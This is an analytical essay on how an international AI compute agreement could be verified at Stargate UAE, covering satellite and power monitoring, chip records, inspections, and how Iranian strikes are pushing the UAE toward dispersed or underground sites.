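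Growth is also easier to follow at a known site. Sentinel-2 satellites would pass over a campus about 18 times between two updates of the register, and a 100 MW hall takes about a year and a half to build. The register lists chips, not buildings, so an extra empty hall would break no rule. Seeing one under construction would still give the other parties more than a year's warning before the site could hold another 126,500 H100-equivalents, at the density Epoch AI assumes for the first phase of Stargate UAE.

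Large sites are also easier to inspect. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. If an AI agreement did the same for data centers and the UAE built the remaining 4 GW of its campus as 40 separate sites of 100 MW, those sites would need 80 inspectors, whereas a single campus could share one larger team. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if the inspectors couldn't establish what the chips were doing, the operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

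*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that verification needs the cooperation of fewer governments when export controls keep most chips in a few countries. In the Gulf, very few governments would have to cooperate. American companies design the chips, Washington approves the exports, and two governments sponsor the largest sites.

The weakness of this case is that a large site can break the rules very quickly. On the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their theoretical speed, the first phase of Stargate UAE would reach the banned 10^24 operations in:

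10^24 ÷ (253,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 4,000 seconds, or 67 minutes

On the more cautious assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^25 operations, it would take a little over three hours. A satellite that passes every few days would be useless against such a run, so inspectors would need continuous access. The drafters accept that allowing large sites gives other states less time to react, but they allowed them because people benefit from the AI services those sites run.

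### Computing capacity somewhere else

A government can know the Abu Dhabi campus well and still learn almost nothing from it about data centers elsewhere in the country. How hard these data centers are to find depends mainly on how much power they draw.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. They cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 MW. That range is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. Aluminum smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and bitcoin mines can also use 10 MW around the clock.

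Newer chips need less. At the 2,021 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI projects for the completed Stargate UAE, the same computing capacity would need only half the power:

10,000 ÷ 2,021 ≈ 4.9 MW

This halving matters because the evidence for detection from orbit does not extend below 10 MW. The sample behind Koopmanschap and Barten's threshold contained no 5 MW site. MIRI's drafters think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they made that judgment in 2025, when such a cluster typically needed more power. Satellites detect buildings and heat, not the computing capacity that agreements limit, so each generation of chips allows more capacity to fit into sites too small to recognize from orbit.

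How much this matters depends on the agreement's limit. MIRI's is 10^24 operations, and two other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set theirs at 10^27. The table uses the drafters' assumptions about speed, which they call optimistic.

| H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power at 2,021 per MW | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 49 MW | 2.8 hours | 117 days |
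| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4.9 MW | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 0.5 MW | 12 days | 32 years |

If only runs above 10^27 operations were dangerous, a violator would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish one within a few months. Such a site would draw 50 to 100 MW, which satellites would have a good chance of finding, so watching large sites would cover most of the danger. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a 5 MW site could break the agreement in little more than a day, and a state could fully monitor every gigawatt campus in the world and still miss the violation.

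Better training methods would also weaken a high limit over time. According to MIRI's drafters, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 10^27 today. They therefore also want to ban research into more efficient training, which is probably the hardest part of their plan to verify and to win support for.

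### What satellites, power data, records and inspectors add

MIRI's drafters rate, based on judgment rather than tests, how useful each method would be to foreign governments looking for clusters of different sizes.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | No use |
| Power monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | No use | No use |
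| Supplier records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten would use them as a first filter for sites above 10 MW. A data center with only 1,000 H100-equivalents lacks the unusual amount of cooling that makes larger ones identifiable.

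The two papers disagree about how useful power data is. The drafters consider it very useful down to 10,000 H100-equivalents, and think governments would share it more readily than other intelligence. They would send inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none had become a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that a utility can see a steady 10 MW load, but that it looks like many others. Their objection is convincing at 10 MW and much weaker at 100 MW, since few customers use that much power around the clock. National totals would not reveal a site of either size, so verifiers would need individual customers' records, which in Abu Dhabi belong to state-owned companies.

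Power data is most useful in combination with images. Either can reveal something unusual that the other misses, so a violator has to make both a site's appearance and its power draw look ordinary.

Supplier records can reveal much smaller sites because they track chips rather than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips as the main approach, partly because the supply chain is narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. But existing records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 sites of 10,000 chips.

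Records are more useful when verifiers also know the size of the declared sites, and here a visible campus does help with finding chips elsewhere. Suppose exporters had delivered 150,000 GB300 chips to the UAE, a year and a half of the reported allowance, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was the only declared site with such chips. At 2,060 watts per chip, the halls could run:

200,000,000 ÷ 2,060 ≈ 97,000 chips

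The other 53,000 would have to be in storage or at another site. Even if the halls could support 280 MW, the upper end of the likely range for an estimate of 200 MW, they would run only about 136,000 chips, and the verifiers could still ask where the remaining 14,000 were.

The same arithmetic doesn't work when the deliveries would fit in the halls, because outsiders cannot see whether the chips are there. An estimate of 200 MW could be 57 MW too high, and 57 MW is enough for about 27,700 chips, or 70,000 H100-equivalents. The error at one declared site could therefore equal the computing capacity of seven undeclared sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

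Inspectors could remove that uncertainty by counting the chips and checking their serial numbers against the register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as something states could do immediately, with cameras to make sure the chips stayed in place. Inspectors would need permission to enter, but no new technology.

Inspectors also need to know where undeclared sites are. MIRI's draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year. If satellite analysis flagged 200 buildings in a country and only one was a data center, checking them all at that rate could take ten years, so inspectors would first need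 other evidence to shorten the list.

A larger flaw is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The United States could also block inspection of a Gulf site that ran American chips for American companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, every member has the right to request an inspection of any other. The drafters may have judged that neither power would sign without a veto, but the veto weakens the agreement where suspicion would be greatest.

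Workers are another source of information, since even an undeclared site would need some. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs nearly ready to use, but warn that the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A leak is most likely during construction, because building a data center takes far more people than running it.

Construction is also the best time to detect a data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is feasible but unlikely, and that a satellite would probably not detect its heat in open coastal water. Building it would be much more conspicuous, because it would need 75 to 100 steel pods, which few shipyards can make, and power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Analysts can track these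 ships by radar satellite and radio transponder.

Repairs would give further chances to observe a site. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times, about once every three hours. Some failures need a technician, so ships would probably have to keep returning to the same spot.

### The danger to a visible site

Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* calls Iran's March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain the first of their kind in an armed conflict. Amazon groups its data centers into "availability zones", which it keeps apart so that one accident will not disable two of them. According to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning*, the attacks hit two zones in the UAE at once, so standard backups failed for many companies, which had to move their data elsewhere. Reuters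 reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Ynetnews also reports damage to Oracle facilities in Dubai, but this is less certain. Dubai's media office at first dismissed Iran's claim of an attack on an Oracle data center as "fake news", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*.

On April 3, Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of Iran's Revolutionary Guard released a video threatening Stargate UAE. The Next Web (2026) describes a blurred satellite view of the desert that gives way to sharp night-vision footage of the campus, with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the map in the video showed the correct location. Days before the video, the Guard had named 18 American technology companies as military targets. Small Wars Journal's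 *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) takes the threat seriously because the Guard had already struck commercial data centers.

Keeping the location off public maps had therefore not hidden it from Iran, and Epoch AI's researchers had found the halls on their own. A campus that large probably can't be hidden from any state with access to satellite images. Withholding its location mostly inconveniences journalists and independent analysts.

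MIRI's drafters count this exposure as an advantage. They argue that other states can more easily watch and disable concentrated chips, and that the risk of losing them would deter a government from cheating. The argument assumes that only states enforcing the agreement would attack. The UAE faces a neighbor that has bombed data centers for its own reasons, so the same exposure gives its planners an argument for spreading the chips out.

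The UAE appears to be considering splitting up its planned 5 GW campus. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Emirati officials had begun reviewing the plan soon after the first Iranian attacks. Four of its six sources said the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive systems, such as those the military uses, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jammers. The first phase should continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

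All six sources spoke anonymously, and Reuters couldn't determine how close the government was to a decision. G42 said work was progressing as planned but that the project's specifics were under "continuous review" for security and resilience, which leaves room for the changes the sources described. The Reuters report is credible as an account of what officials were discussing, but nobody has published evidence that construction has started at any of the new locations.

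Clubic argues that dispersal will reduce training performance, because the cables between the chips are practically part of the machine. The loss hardly matters for inference, which appears to be the main purpose of the first phase. If the partners mostly want to serve users, dispersal offers protection with little loss of performance, and the plan is more likely to go ahead.

### Which signs survive dispersal

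Dispersal alone would not make the sites hard to see. If the UAE built the remaining 4 GW in units of 100 MW, as Khazna has done so far, there would be 40 sites, each ten times as large as the smallest that satellites reliably detect. Keeping every site below 10 MW would take more than 400 sites, each with its own power connection, staff and security, which would be a strange way to build a network for cloud customers.

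Forty sites would be more work for outside analysts but manageable under an agreement that required sites to be declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, using about 1,400 surveillance cameras. Forty data centers in a country as small as the UAE would probably not break the draft's rule against spreading chips over too many places.

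Dispersal would also make accounting harder, because the uncertainties add up. If an error in the cooling estimate affected all 40 sites in the same way, the total error would be as large as for a single 4 GW campus. The verifiers would also have to ask whether they had found all the sites, which is hardly an issue with a single fenced campus.

The strikes on Amazon are a reason to doubt that dispersal would provide much safety, since Amazon had already spread its data centers over separate zones and Iran hit two of them. With more sites, each successful strike would destroy less, but all the sites would still be in a small country within range of the same missiles. That may be why the officials are also considering air defenses and underground construction, which would affect verification much more than dispersal would.

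### Which signs survive burial

| Outside sign | Dispersed sites | Underground sites |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Visible at each site | Visible as digging, excavated rock and access roads |
| Number and size of halls | Visible | Lost once the roof is covered |
| Cooling equipment | Visible, in smaller groups | Heat must still reach the surface, but the units may be hard to count |
| Substations and power lines | Visible, with smaller connections | Mostly visible |
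| Chip deliveries | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The digging would be conspicuous. At 5 kW per square meter, the density Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply, a 100 MW data center needs about 20,000 square meters of floor. If the space were 10 meters high and the broken rock took up half as much room again as solid rock:

20,000 × 10 × 1.5 = 300,000 cubic meters

In a heap 5 meters high, this would cover 60,000 square meters, or about 600 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. Its volume is also about three times that of the concrete that crews had poured for the first phase of Stargate UAE by late 2025. Road tunnels, mines and water projects produce similar heaps, so finding one would justify a closer look but would not prove that a data center was there. Measuring the heap would still give a rough upper limit on the size of the underground space, much as counting halls does for a surface site.

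Power connections are the next best sign. According to MIRI, a buried transmission line would take a long time to build, and satellites could see the work. A new line and substation leading to a hillside with no factory or town nearby would need an explanation. The line's capacity would limit the site's power, as it does for an ordinary data center.

Burying a site would weaken power estimates based on cooling equipment the most. The servers would still give off as much heat, which would have to escape somewhere, so thermal images might show that the site was running. But an underground site may not have rows of standard chillers to count, so analysts would have little basis for estimating its power in megawatts.

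Seismometers could help with underground sites because they can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the method especially useful there, but only for confirming a suspicion, because someone has to place the sensors close to the site. The host would have to agree to this, or another state would have to place them secretly.

If verifiers knew from supplier records that 100,000 chips had entered the country, they could ask to see them wherever the government had put them. Burying data centers therefore shifts verification from satellites to chip records and inspectors. A government could bury its data centers without losing much credibility if it accepted inspections. If it refused, it would be asking others to trust it without seeing inside.

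### Protection or concealment

Underground construction would also make the draft's ban on deliberate concealment harder to apply, because a concrete roof under several meters of rock hinders satellites whether the owner built it to stop missiles or to hide from verifiers. The 1972 treaty addressed part of this problem by not requiring states to change their current construction practices. MIRI's draft has no such exception, and underground data centers are not yet an established practice in the Gulf that such an exception could protect. The parties would need a rule for these cases, for example that a state may bury a data center if it declares the site before digging and admits inspectors during construction.

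Declaring every large cluster, with its location and number of chips, also creates a list of targets. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this risk in the 1991 START treaty by exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. Verification requires sharing a site's location only with the other parties.

That would reassure the UAE only if it trusted everyone with access. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would pass all its information to both the United States and China. The United States has sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Iran with satellite images, so the UAE might reasonably hesitate to give China the serial numbers and locations of its most valuable chips, although the locations of the largest sites would be known anyway.

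Since 1992, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January under an agreement not to attack them. The exchanges have continued through several armed crises. A similar agreement covering declared data centers would give Gulf states a reason to keep their sites few and visible, because declaring a site would then protect it. But Iran would have to join, and it has already struck data centers and threatened the largest one.
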